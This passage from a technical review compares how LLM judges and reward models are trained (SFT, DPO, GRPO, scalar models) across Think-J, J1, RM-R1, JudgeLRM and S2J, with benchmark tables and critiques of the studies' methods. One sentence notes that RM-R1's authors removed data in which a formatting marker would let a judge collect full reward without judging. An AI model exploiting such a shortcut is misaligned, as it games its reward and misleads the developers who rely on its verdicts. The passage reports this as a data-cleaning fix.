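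Most of the gain after SFT was on RMB, where accuracy rose by 2.0 points, and on RewardBench, where it rose by 1.5. Accuracy on PPE's correctness half rose by 0.2. Having the judge write principles mattered more, as the fully trained judge scored 67.5% without them, 2.4 points lower than with them.

The reinforcement learning stage took 15.6 hours and the SFT stage took 19.2, although the SFT figure includes the general instruction data. Reinforcement learning was more sensitive to its settings, however. Liu and colleagues tried four weights for the KL penalty, and when the weight was too small, the judge collapsed on a few categories, such as ordinary chat in RewardBench.

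Trace SFT fell short of reinforcement learning by different amounts in the two projects, and the most obvious difference between them is the teacher. DeepSeek-GRM was trained on a large number of traces from a model many times its size, while most of Think-J's examples came from models no better than the judge. A developer with a strong teacher and plenty of labelled pairs therefore has less reason to expect a large gain from reinforcement learning.

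### Fixed pairs of judgments against fresh ones

Think-J also has a version trained with DPO. If the judge picks the right answer from a pair, the critic writes a trace arguing for the wrong one, which becomes the rejected judgment. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the critic writes a trace arguing for the right one, which becomes the preferred judgment. The loss is the DPO loss plus the SFT loss on the preferred judgment.

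The DPO judge scored 83.3% with Qwen and 83.2% with Llama, closing about two thirds of the gap between trace SFT and GRPO for Qwen and nine tenths for Llama. Most of GRPO's advantage over SFT seems to come from learning from wrong judgments as well as right ones, which doesn't require fresh samples during training.

The critic also helped. Without it, pairing right and wrong judgments sampled from the judge itself gave 81.7% and 81.2%. Removing the SFT term from the loss gave 82.5% and 81.2%. Comparing GRPO with either of these simpler versions would have made it look better.

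For Qwen, GRPO's remaining lead over DPO is 2.0 points, just beyond sampling error. The lead comes from hard chat pairs (78.6% against 74.2%) and safety (85.9% against 83.5%). The two judges are level in the reasoning category (80.4% against 80.5%), where one would expect a method for training reasoning to help.

The lead for Llama is 0.9 points, but the numbers are doubtful. The GRPO row matches the row for Reinforce++, another online algorithm, in all four categories. The DPO row matches a row that Huang and colleagues list elsewhere as GRPO with a smaller format term. Two training runs almost never agree to a tenth of a point in every category, so at least two of these rows are probably copying errors. The main Think-J results are also for whichever of the online and offline judges scored higher on RewardBench. Choosing the better of two on the test itself inflates the result a little.

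More rounds of DPO didn't reliably help. With Llama on HelpSteer2, three successive rounds gave 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2%. On HH-RLHF, they gave 77.3%, 78.4% and 78.9%. The main result for Llama on HH-RLHF, presumably from the online judge, is 81.1%, so GRPO may have led by about 2 points there as well.

J1, trained with GRPO, and EvalPlanner, trained with DPO, provide a second comparison of the two methods, on about 22,000 shared pairs. At 70B, the EvalPlanner scores come from the version trained from Llama-3.3-70B, which Whitehouse and colleagues use as the baseline for J1's gains. J1 leads by 2.7 points on the correctness half of PPE. The margin of error on that gap is between 1.1 and 2.5 points, depending on how similar the five pairs from each question are, so the lead is probably real. It is also fairly even, at 4.3 points on competition maths, 3.8 on code and 3.0 on following precise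 instructions.

None of the other gaps between the 70B models is convincing. EvalPlanner is 0.5 points ahead on RewardBench, even though Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of J1 to keep. J1 leads by 3.4 points (12 pairs) on JudgeBench and by 3.9 points (8 pairs) on FollowBenchEval.

J1's lead over EvalPlanner is larger at 8B, at 6.4 points on PPE's correctness half, 2.7 on RewardBench, 5.3 on RM-Bench and 11.8 on JudgeBench. All of these gaps exceed sampling error, although the two judges may not have been scored by the same rule on RM-Bench. The large lead partly reflects how unusually poorly this DPO judge transferred to other tests. EvalPlanner-8B scored 52.8% on PPE's correctness half, below the 54.7% of the plain prompted Llama-3.1-8B, and was 2 points below that model on JudgeBench. It gained 13.5 points on RewardBench, so the training did work on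 tests that resemble the training pairs.

J1-8B's lead over EvalPlanner-8B on PPE also depends on the scoring rule. It leads by about 6 points under the usual single-order scoring, but by only 1.8 points (39.1% to 37.3%) when a judge must be right in both orders. The lead shrinks because J1 changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order was swapped, compared with 26% for EvalPlanner. EvalPlanner-8B still showed position bias on JudgeBench, where it was right 38% of the time in one order and 63% in the other.

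EvalPlanner and J1 differ in more than the algorithm. EvalPlanner goes through a round of SFT before DPO and writes a plan before it sees the answers, while J1 does neither. The plan-first format probably doesn't explain the difference in results, since J1 did about as well with a plan-first prompt, but tuning could. For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues tried four KL weights for the 8B judge and kept the best, and they removed the KL penalty for the 70B judge to allow more exploration.

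### The traces a judge starts from

In Think-J, changing the 707 starting examples reversed the ranking of GRPO and DPO. DeepSeek-R1 produces long reasoning followed by a short explanation that summarizes it. Huang and colleagues deleted the long reasoning and trained the judge only on the summary, a step they call trace clipping.

In one example, the task is to summarize in three words a sentence about a budding photographer who wants to make a career out of taking creative photos. The candidates are "Find creative photos" and "Pictures capture moments". R1's reasoning returns repeatedly to what "find" implies and whether "capture moments" is too generic. The summary left after clipping R1's output contains the main point, that the first candidate at least keeps the idea of creativity.

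One experiment compared three ways of starting Llama-3-8B before training it on HelpSteer2 with either DPO or GRPO. With no starting examples, DPO scored 79.1% on RewardBench and GRPO 80.8%. With the full R1 traces, DPO scored 81.4% and GRPO 78.7%. With the clipped traces, DPO scored 83.2% and GRPO 84.1%.

GRPO leads DPO in two of these three comparisons, by 1.7 and 0.9 points. DPO leads by 2.7 points with the full traces, and only this gap clearly exceeds sampling error. GRPO also did worse with full traces than with none. These results come from one model with one run per cell, and the doubts about copied rows apply to two of the cells, but they suggest that the choice of starting traces matters at least as much as the choice between the two algorithms.

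Huang and colleagues think the full traces hurt because most judgments depend on one key factor, so a long step-by-step analysis adds little. Another possible explanation is that GRPO limited each judgment to 3,072 tokens, and a judge imitating R1's full reasoning may have run out of room before reaching a verdict. It would then have earned no reward, even if its reasoning was fine. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

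They also varied the source of the starting examples, using SFT alone. Llama-3-8B scored 68.3% after training on a thousand random examples built on Chatbot Arena data, no better than the 68.8% it scored when prompted. With a thousand random examples from Skywork's preference data, which its makers had checked more carefully, it scored 75.4%. Choosing Skywork pairs that the model had previously failed on gave 76.1%, and choosing those with the longest traces gave 74.2%. The difference between the two datasets is large, but the differences among the ways of choosing from Skywork's data are within sampling error, so the evidence for picking hard examples is weak.

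Judges trained on R1's traces did substantially better than judges trained on traces from DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, or on verdicts alone. Good starting traces help reinforcement learning, but GRPO with no starting examples still gained 12 points over the prompted model.

### Fine-tuned judges that answer first

Several of the widest gaps in the table are between a judge that reasons before its verdict and one that doesn't. These gaps could come from reinforcement learning or from the reasoning itself.

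In Think-J, verdict-only SFT had very different effects on the two models. On HelpSteer2 it raised Qwen from 77.4% to 83.5%, ahead of both trace SFT and DPO. GRPO scored 1.8 points higher than verdict-only SFT, a borderline difference. That would be a small gain for anyone who needs only a verdict, since the GRPO judge has to write several hundred words each time. GRPO was 4.6 points better in the reasoning category and slightly worse on safety.

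The same recipe lowered Llama's score from 68.8% to 54.6%. The trained model scored 41.5% on safety pairs, which is worse than guessing. This looks like a failed training run, so it is weak evidence about verdict-only SFT in general. Using it as the baseline would credit GRPO with a gain of nearly 30 points.

JudgeLRM's main comparison has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the JudgeLM dataset, once with GRPO and once with SFT, and tested both judges against PandaLM's human labels. The GRPO judge had an F1 score of 75.1, and the SFT judge had 68.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

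A sample output shows that the SFT judge scores first and explains afterwards. The task is to choose the better set of study notes on the history of the USA. One answer repeatedly describes the country's history as "tumultuous", and the other lists dated events. All three human annotators preferred the list. The SFT judge gives both answers a 5, then describes them as relevant and accurate. It also criticizes "the response" for mentioning the same events twice, without specifying which one. JudgeLRM compares the two at length and gives them 2 and 9.

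So Chen and colleagues changed both the training method and the position of the explanation, which they moved from after the verdict to before it. Separating the two effects would require a third judge, fine-tuned on traces that precede the scores. JudgeLM's developers trained one on a small dataset and found no gain in accuracy, but they measured agreement with GPT-4, not with people.

The gap in F1 also makes the difference look larger than it is. By plain agreement with the human labels, JudgeLRM scored 78.3% and the SFT judge 73.6%. That 4.7-point gap is still larger than the margin of sampling error, which is at most 3.7 points on a test of about 1,000 pairs. But part of the gap depends on JudgeLRM's elaborate reward, which includes terms for matching GPT-4's scores. Without those terms, the lead over SFT was 2.2 points, within the margin.

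On the JudgeLM test, where GPT-4 supplied the labels as it did in training, the lead was smaller still. JudgeLRM-7B's agreement with GPT-4 was 1.7 points higher than the SFT judge's, just beyond sampling error for 5,000 pairs. The 3B JudgeLRM led the 3B SFT judge by 0.1 points on JudgeLM and 7.1 on PandaLM. Reinforcement learning made little difference on data like the training set but helped more on PandaLM, which is less like it.

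Wu and colleagues found a much more extreme version of the same pattern. Their judges answer a yes-or-no question about a single image, such as whether it is safe, looks natural, or matches a caption. They trained two judges from Qwen3-VL-30B on six such tasks together, one with SFT and one with GRPO.

On new images from the same six datasets, the average F1 was 79.9 for SFT, 79.7 for GRPO and 67.3 for the prompted model. In five of the tasks, the two trained judges were within 2 points of each other, less than sampling error. On the sixth, a test of harmful images called UnsafeBench, SFT led by 4.3 points, which is more than chance would explain with 2,037 images. When Wu and colleagues trained a separate judge for each task, GRPO led on five of the six, by up to 4.6 points, but training one judge on all six tasks together removed that advantage.

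The judges were also tested on MJ-Bench, another image benchmark, where they had to choose the safer of two images or the one that better fit a caption. They had trained on both kinds of question, but never with two images. On safety, the GRPO judge scored 82.2, the prompted model 73.1 and the SFT judge 49.4. On captions, they scored 60.6, 59.4 and 55.8. The 33-point safety gap between the GRPO and SFT judges is the largest in any of these comparisons, and too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

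Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the judge what makes an image unsafe, while SFT taught it a response to a familiar prompt, but their training prompts allow another explanation. Under the SFT prompt, the judge must reply with a single word and no explanation. Under the GRPO prompt, it must reason before giving a label. When asked to choose between two images, a model trained only to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" may still give one of those answers, or always choose the image in the same position, even if it can still recognise an unsafe image. Writing a few sentences of reasoning first could help a judge adapt to the new question.

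As with JudgeLRM, a comparison with an SFT judge that reasons before answering would show whether the improvement on unfamiliar data comes from reasoning or from reinforcement learning. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Mahan and colleagues trained a reasoning judge with DPO, and it beat their verdict-only judge by more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. This suggests that reasoning helps a judge generalize whatever the training algorithm. But REAL's gain over a fine-tuned judge that already reasoned also came entirely from unfamiliar tests, so reinforcement learning may help as well.

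### Tasks that need more reasoning

If reinforcement learning improves a judge's reasoning, its advantage over SFT should be largest on judgments that require the most reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested this on five groups of PandaLM questions, in which the share that need reasoning ranges from 6.7% for office software to 28.7% for entertainment and media.

Their first claim is that SFT helps less where more reasoning is needed. The trend supporting it could easily be chance ($R^2 = 0.53$, $p \approx 0.17$). SFT raised F1 by 15.2 points for office software and by 5.6 points for entertainment.

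The second claim has stronger support. JudgeLRM's lead over the SFT judge grew from zero for office software to 4.5 points for entertainment, with a slope of 0.20, an $R^2$ of 0.95 and a $p$-value of about 0.005. Taken alone, this trend is the paper's best evidence that reinforcement learning helps with reasoning in particular.

There are reasons to be cautious about this pattern. The groups have between 104 and 195 questions, so each of these leads is smaller than its sampling error, and five measurements this noisy fall almost exactly on a line partly by luck. JudgeLRM's gains over the prompted model also shrink as the need for reasoning rises, from 15.2 points for office software to 10.1 for entertainment, though the slope is half as steep as for SFT and the $p$-value is about 0.4. Whatever limited SFT's gains on the groups that need more reasoning seems to have limited reinforcement learning's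 gains too, but less.

The group results also don't fully account for JudgeLRM's overall lead. It leads by 7.1 F1 points on the whole test but by no more than 4.5 in any of the five groups, which cover about 700 of the 1,000 questions. Either its lead was larger on the remaining questions, or the overall F1 reflects a difference in how the two judges handle ties.

The measure of reasoning is also questionable. GPT-4 rated how much reasoning each judgment needs on a scale from 1 to 10, and Chen and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as needing it. They checked 100 ratings by hand and found good agreement, but one of their two published examples is wrong. In it, the user asks for a solution to $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, and the two answers are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. GPT-4 rated this judgment 3, on the grounds that it takes minimal reasoning to see that $x = 2$ is correct. GPT-4 didn't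 do the arithmetic, and $x = 2$ is incorrect because substituting it gives −20. The human annotators called the pair a tie, presumably because both answers are wrong.

### Scalar models on the same labels

A developer who only needs a number for each answer could train a scalar reward model on the same pairs. In Think-J, a scalar model built from Llama-3-8B scored 83.9% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, and the GRPO judge, which writes out its reasoning, scored 84.1%. The scalar model scored 91.8% in the reasoning category, 14 points above the GRPO judge, but scored lower on safety and ordinary chat.

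With Qwen2.5-7B, the scalar model scored 77.3%, 8 points below GRPO, and 61.4% in the reasoning category. The same recipe and labels gave results 30 points apart in that category, depending on the starting model. The Qwen result could reflect poor training settings as easily as a real weakness of scalar models. On HH-RLHF, the better Think-J judge beat the scalar model by a more typical 1.4 points with Llama and 3.0 with Qwen.

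Giving a scalar model written critiques to read didn't help much. Huang and colleagues tested two such hybrids, one that writes its own critiques and one that reads R1's. On HelpSteer2, neither clearly beat the plain scalar model with either base model. The researchers suggest that the text adds noise to the score.

Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model from Gemma-2-27B on all the DeepSeek-GRM data that suited it. On average it was 1.3 points behind the fully trained judge, 68.6% to 69.9%. That average hides large differences in both directions:

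- On PPE's correctness half, the scalar model led by 66.7% to 59.8%.
- On PPE's human votes, it led by 68.3% to 64.7%.
- On RewardBench, the judge led by 86.0% to 81.7%.
- On RMB, the judge led by 69.0% to 57.9%.

All four gaps are probably too large to be sampling error. The scalar model won on the test with objectively correct answers, which is awkward for the case for reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up on hidden features of correct solutions, while a judge has to work through the solution and may not do that well enough. The judge's remaining advantage is that it can be sampled repeatedly. Adding up the scores from 32 judgments raised its average to 71.0%. Using a second scalar model to discard the 16 that looked least reliable raised the average to 72.8%, but the judge's accuracy on PPE's correctness half was still only 63.2%.

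Judges that reason may cope better with bad labels. In Huang and colleagues' test with HH-RLHF data of varying quality, the scalar model matched or beat Think-J on the two cleaner groups but fell below random guessing on the noisier ones, where Think-J held up. They measured quality by how strongly a reward model preferred the labelled winner, so many labels in the worst group are probably reversed. A scalar model that learns reversed labels will do worse than chance on a test with correct ones.

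Think-J may have held up because having to give reasons for a verdict protects a judge from bad labels, or because the judge hardly learned from those labels. It had already reached 76% to 80% after the 707 clean examples, and if all eight of its sampled judgments contradict a reversed label, GRPO gets no signal from that pair. Measuring how often the trained judge agrees with the noisy labels would help distinguish the two explanations. Learning little from labels that contradict its judgments helps a judge when the labels are wrong, but it would be just as slow to learn from such labels when they are correct.

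## Starting from a model that already reasons

Many of the judges compared so far started from ordinary chat models. A developer can also start from a reasoning model, which has already learned to write long traces when solving maths, code and science problems. Such a model can often judge well with only a prompt, so judge-specific RL may improve it less.

### J1's gains by starting model

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 from two Llama chat models and from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. The table gives their 2025 scores in percent, and those of reasoning models not trained as judges. The PPE score is the average of that benchmark's two halves.

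| Model | Average | RewardBench | JudgeBench | PPE | FollowBenchEval | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 69.5 | 32.3 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 54.0 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 54.7 | 73.7 | 30.5 | 58.9 | 40.9 | 69.3 |
| J1-8B | 61.9 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 59.8 | 48.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.3 | 85.4 | 48.6 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 69.5 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 67.4 | 86.9 | 46.0 | 68.6 | 54.6 | 80.8 |
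| J1-70B | 75.0 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.3 | 90.9 | 70.8 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 88.1 |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | 80.8 | 93.6 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 90.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.4 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4 | 90.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 88.6 |

The average gain was 13.6 points for the 8B Llama, 10.7 for the 70B Llama and 3.5 for Qwen3-32B, which could already reason. Some of this decline occurs because a better starting model has fewer errors left to fix. J1's training removed 26% of the 8B model's errors, 30% of the 70B model's and 15% of Qwen's. Qwen's improvement was therefore about half that of the Llama models by share of errors removed, compared with a quarter to a third in points. Qwen3 also comes from a different model family, and its judge trained on pairwise and pointwise tasks together, so its earlier reasoning training may not explain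 the whole difference.

On JudgeBench, the Qwen judge gained 0.6 points, or two pairs out of 350. The standard error of each score is about 2.4 points, so this is no evidence of an improvement. On the correctness half of PPE, the same judge gained 10.3 points, rising from 66.5% to 76.8%. That is far beyond sampling error and more than either Llama judge gained. The difference between the two benchmarks is odd, because both test whether a judge can pick the correct answer to a hard question.

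The untrained model's PPE score may be misleadingly low. On pairs from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 53.6%, barely above guessing and well below the 61.2% of Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write long reasoning. This is possibly because Whitehouse and colleagues limited each judgment to 4,096 tokens, and a reasoning model can use all of them on a hard question before it gives a verdict. An unfinished judgment earns no reward, so RL would have taught the judge to finish in time. J1's largest gain within PPE was on GPQA, at 15 points, which fits this explanation. If so, a developer could have gotten part of the gain by raising the limit.

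Accuracy on PPE's human votes probably didn't change. The table lists Qwen3-32B's vote score as 66.5, the same as its correctness score, which looks like a copying error. Whitehouse and colleagues list J1's gain on the combined score as 5.1 points, which implies that the model scored about 66.9% on votes before training and 66.8% after it.

### Reasoning models with no training as judges

DeepSeek made the R1-distilled Llamas by fine-tuning Llama models on 800,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Whitehouse and colleagues treat them as having the same base models as J1, so comparing them with the original Llamas gives a rough idea of how general reasoning training affects judging. It raised the average score by 6.4 points at 8B and 3.1 at 70B, well short of J1's gains from only 22,000 pairs. On RM-Bench, it achieved most of J1's gain, 15.3 of 19.4 points at 8B and 11.3 of 13.2 at 70B. On JudgeBench,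 the distilled models scored slightly below the original Llamas.

J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask also beat two much stronger general models from early 2025, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on average score and on three of the five benchmarks. Its lead over o3 was clear on RewardBench (7.2 points) and FollowBenchEval (10.3 points). o3 led by 4.3 points on JudgeBench, but that gap amounts to 15 pairs and could be sampling error. Most of J1-Qwen's performance came from its starting model, Qwen3-32B, which averaged 77.3% before J1 training, level with o3.

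*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) gives some idea of how much Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge depends on reasoning. It limited the model to 64 tokens per judgment, too few for a real reasoning trace. The model scored 86.8% on RewardBench, 72.6% on RM-Bench and 61.5% on JudgeBench, compared with 90.9%, 88.1% and 70.8% in Whitehouse and colleagues' test, where it had room to reason. The tests also used different prompts and scoring rules, but a gap of 15.5 points on RM-Bench is hard to explain by those differences. J1's training added 2.2 points to the 88.1% on RM-Bench.

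### RM-R1

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge that first classifies each question as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning question, it solves the problem and checks both answers against its own solution. For a chat question, it writes a list of criteria, weights them, justifies its choices, and then compares the answers on each criterion. Both answers are already in the prompt when the judge writes its solution or criteria, so they can influence what it writes. EvalPlanner avoids this by writing its plan before it sees the answers.

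The training set has about 73,000 pairs, mostly from Skywork's preference data. Chen, Li and colleagues first removed about 30% of the Skywork pairs, because the rejected answers from one source consistently contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. A judge could have earned the full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker.

Training from a chat model had two stages:

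1. **Distillation.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote traces for about 8,700 pairs. Roughly a quarter reached the wrong verdict. For those, o3 received the failed trace and the correct verdict, and wrote a corrected trace.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The judge wrote seven judgments for each of 64,000 pairs. GRPO rewarded a correct verdict with 1 and a wrong one with −1.

The corrected traces have the same weakness as Prometheus's feedback, since o3 knew the verdict before it wrote the reasoning.

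Chen, Li and colleagues also trained versions of the 32B judge without parts of the recipe. All started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model. Dashes mark unreported scores.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | – | – |
| Verdict-only SFT, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Distillation, about 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Verdict-only SFT, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
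| Distillation, then verdict-only SFT | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| RL alone, plain prompt | 89.5 | – | – |
| RL alone, RM-R1's prompt | 90.8 | – | – |
| Distillation, then RL | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

They conclude that RL alone is insufficient, but the RewardBench results support this only weakly. RL with a plain prompt accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, the better prompt added 1.3, and distillation added only 0.6, which is within sampling error. Distillation did make training steadier. The reward of a 14B judge trained with RL but no distillation dropped sharply near the end of training, while the reward of a distilled judge kept rising.

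Adding RL after distillation raised the score by 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB. But the RL stage used seven times as many pairs as distillation, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. The experiment doesn't include the natural comparison, a judge distilled on all 73,000 pairs.

The benefit of writing a trace is clearer. Distillation on 9,000 pairs beat verdict-only SFT on the full set by 6 points on RMB, although it was 2 points behind on RewardBench. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would see almost no difference between the full-set SFT judge, at 90.9%, and the complete RM-R1, at 91.4%.

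One published example compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists eleven symptoms and Answer B explains seven. A judge trained by RL without distillation prefers A for its wide range and clear layout. RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and picks B, which Chen, Li and colleagues mark as correct. Accuracy is a sensible criterion for a medical question, but RM-R1 applies it badly when it faults A for including vision loss, a known complication of the disease.

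RM-R1 also trained judges from R1-distilled Qwen models, which skipped the distillation stage because they could already reason. At 32B, this made almost no difference to the average over the three benchmarks (81.5%, against 81.2% when starting from the chat model). The judges that started from reasoning models averaged 1.8 points higher at 14B and 4.7 points lower at 7B. At every size, they scored 12 to 17 points higher on RM-Bench's maths pairs but lower on RMB, which covers everyday helpfulness and harmlessness. The gap on RMB was 11 points at 7B and 3 at 32B.

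### RL on top of a distilled reasoning model

RM-R1's published scores don't include the R1-distilled models before judge training, so they can't show what RL added to them. *S2J* includes those baselines at 7B, measured in 2025:

| Judge | PPE, correctness | PPE, votes | RewardBench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model, prompted | 56.7 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 71.4 | 66.9 |
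| RM-R1, from the chat model | 62.0 | 65.2 | 85.2 | 72.9 | 71.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B, prompted | 61.0 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1, from the R1-distilled model | 64.7 | 53.5 | 80.1 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| RRM-7B, from the R1-distilled model | 64.6 | 58.8 | 82.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

RM-R1's training added 4.4 points to the chat model but only 1.3 to the reasoning model. The reasoning model improved on three of the four scores by 2.5 to 5 points, but its accuracy on human votes fell by 6.3. The size of that drop is uncertain because *S2J* tested at most 512 items from each subset.

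RRM-7B, from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), did better from the same start, gaining 3.7 points. Guo, Chi and colleagues trained R1-distilled Qwen models with GRPO on about 420,000 pairs, using a reward of 1 or −1. People, GPT-4o or automatic checkers labelled the pairs, which cover chat and problems with known answers.

Guo and colleagues also trained a control called DirectJudge on the same pairs and starting models, but it gave its verdict without reasoning first. At 32B, the reasoning judge scored 91.2% on RewardBench and DirectJudge scored 90.4%. The gap was much wider in the reasoning category, at 98.3% to 90.9% for the 32B models and 90.0% to 79.5% for the 7B models. DirectJudge did better on hard chat at 32B (85.1% to 81.1%) and on safety at 7B (85.5% to 80.7%). Writing out reasoning therefore helped most on problems the judge had to work through, and sometimes lowered scores on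 other problems.

RL also changed how the 32B judge reasons. Guo and colleagues counted keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively" in its traces. Signs of self-checking rose from 53% of judgments before training to 63% after, while signs of breaking the problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. They interpret this as more thorough judging, but keyword counts are weak evidence for that, because a judge can write "wait" without finding a mistake. In one of their examples, the trained judge notes that the user's notation more likely means exponentiation, but still settles on multiplication.

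### Solving a problem but misjudging the answers

*S2J* had models solve questions from PPE and also judge pairs of answers to the same questions. On average, better solvers were better judges, as Tan and colleagues had found on JudgeBench. But the models misjudged the answers to between 14.9% and 35.2% of the questions they had solved. When the prompt included the correct answer, judging accuracy rose to about 95% for all of them. The models could use a solution when they had one, but they were worse at finding it while judging than when solving the question directly.

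In one case, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$. Substituting gives $7 = 3f(8) + 1$, so $f(8) = 2$, the point is (8, 2), and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solves this problem correctly on its own, but as a judge it praises an answer that halves the 4 to get (2, 2) and marks down the answer that gives 10.

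Part of the measured gap comes from lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses will get a quarter of them right by luck and then judge the answers no better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 44.5% of the GPQA questions it solved, its highest rate on any benchmark tested. But it still misjudged 33.7% of those it solved in competition maths, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

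S2J addresses this by making the judge solve the question first and rewarding both the solution and the verdict, each worth half a point. If the question has a known answer, a program checks the solution. Otherwise, a scalar reward model scores the solution and the two answers being judged, and the solution earns its half point if its score is closer to the better answer's than to the worse answer's. S2J drops this part of the reward when the scalar model ranks the two answers wrongly.

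| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | PPE, correctness | PPE, votes | Solved questions it misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| Solution and verdict | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse judge. Adding the solution reward to the verdict reward added 3 points on correctness, and the judge misjudged far fewer of the questions it had solved. The training used 20,000 pairs and no traces from a stronger model, although the reward did use outside help from a scalar model.

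S2J started from a chat model, but it also measured reasoning models. The R1-distilled Qwen-7B misjudged 30.2% of the questions it had solved, so general reasoning training doesn't remove the problem. Further training from that model, using a reward for the verdict alone, lowered the figure to 23.6% for RM-R1 and 25.6% for RRM. This is the most specific evidence of what judge-specific RL can add to a model that already reasons. It makes the model more likely to use a solution it can find.

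### Trace length and running cost

During training of the 8B J1 model, most pairwise traces settled at around 500 tokens, and pointwise traces at 300 to 400. At those lengths, comparing every pair among ten answers would take 45 comparisons and about 22,500 tokens, while scoring each answer once would take about 3,500.

A knockout tournament limits the number of comparisons, needing only nine to choose one of ten answers. Guo and colleagues had RRM-32B choose among eight solutions to each problem in a set of competition maths problems. The knockout picked a correct solution 90.0% of the time with seven comparisons per problem. A rating system that compared all the candidates with each other, which takes up to 28 comparisons, reached 90.3%.

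Chen, Li and colleagues trained and tested a 14B reasoning model with token limits from 512 to 8,192, and its average score rose with the limit. Guo and colleagues found the same on RewardBench at three model sizes. These results mostly show that a model that normally reasons at length does badly when the limit cuts it off. They don't establish that longer traces make better judges, because raising a limit isn't the same as making a judge write more.

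Other evidence suggests that longer reasoning does not always help. JudgeLRM gained nothing from a reward for length, and Think-J did better after starting from trimmed traces. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models mark answers, and compared verdicts given within ten tokens with verdicts given after extended reasoning. As of June 2026, the quick verdict was more accurate on maths for 8 of 13 judges, and reasoning was more accurate on general questions for 8 of 13. Thirteen coin flips would give at least 8 heads 29% of the time, so neither count is strong evidence. The effect on a single judge could still be large. Qwen3-4B scored 94.6% on a test of pronoun resolution with reasoning and 71.4% without it.

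A scalar model scores responses without generating a trace. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one from the same Llama-3.1-8B on J1's data, and it averaged 66.6% over the five benchmarks, compared with 69.2% for J1-8B. (Both figures appear to use single-order scoring throughout, which is why J1's is higher than in the first table.) J1-8B therefore gained 2.6 points over the scalar model by generating 500 tokens per judgment.

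### Prompted and specialised judges in 2026

General models have kept improving since J1 and RM-R1 appeared. *RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 prompted judges on comparisons of multi-turn conversations and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 1,959, using 1,723 tokens per comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 1,867 with 934 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,510 with 549. Many judges in the middle of the ranking used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, reached 1,695 at less than a tenth of Gemini's price. The test left out models trained as judges, so it can't show whether one of them would have matched the prompted models.

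*JudgePanel*, from August 2026, included both specialised judges and general models, and found that the specialised judges don't consistently beat the general models. An 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average rank of 10.2 over four benchmarks, just ahead of DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a specialised judge more than three times its size, at 10.5. *JudgePanel* also reports that judges trained only by RL do worse than similarly sized judges that had SFT first. That comparison mixes judges with different starting models and data, so it is weaker evidence than RM-R1's ablations.

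Specialised judges can also be less flexible. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested several on custom criteria, such as whether a reply could harm a company's brand. As of March 2026, they did worse on average than a prompted Qwen2.5-7B of similar size. Some, like the ShieldGemma safety filters, had learned a much narrower task than general judging, so this result is weak evidence about judges like J1.

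A scalar model may be the strongest competitor on the older benchmarks. In October 2026, Nandakishore measured Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which supplied part of S2J's reward, at 97.6% on RewardBench, 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench. It scored higher than J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask on all three, although it is a quarter of the size and writes no trace. The tests of the two models weren't identical, and such high scores should be treated with care because Land found that one leading reward model agreed with wrong labels suspiciously often.

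Training on labels has a clearer advantage when the right verdict depends on something a general model doesn't know. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), models sorted management research pitches into four tiers of quality. Eleven frontier reasoning models averaged 31.1% accuracy in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 27.1% in May. Guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuned models beat all of these models and a majority vote of human experts. The labels came from institutions' past decisions, which a judge may not be able to infer from the pitch, however long it reasons.

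## Using the trained judge to train another model

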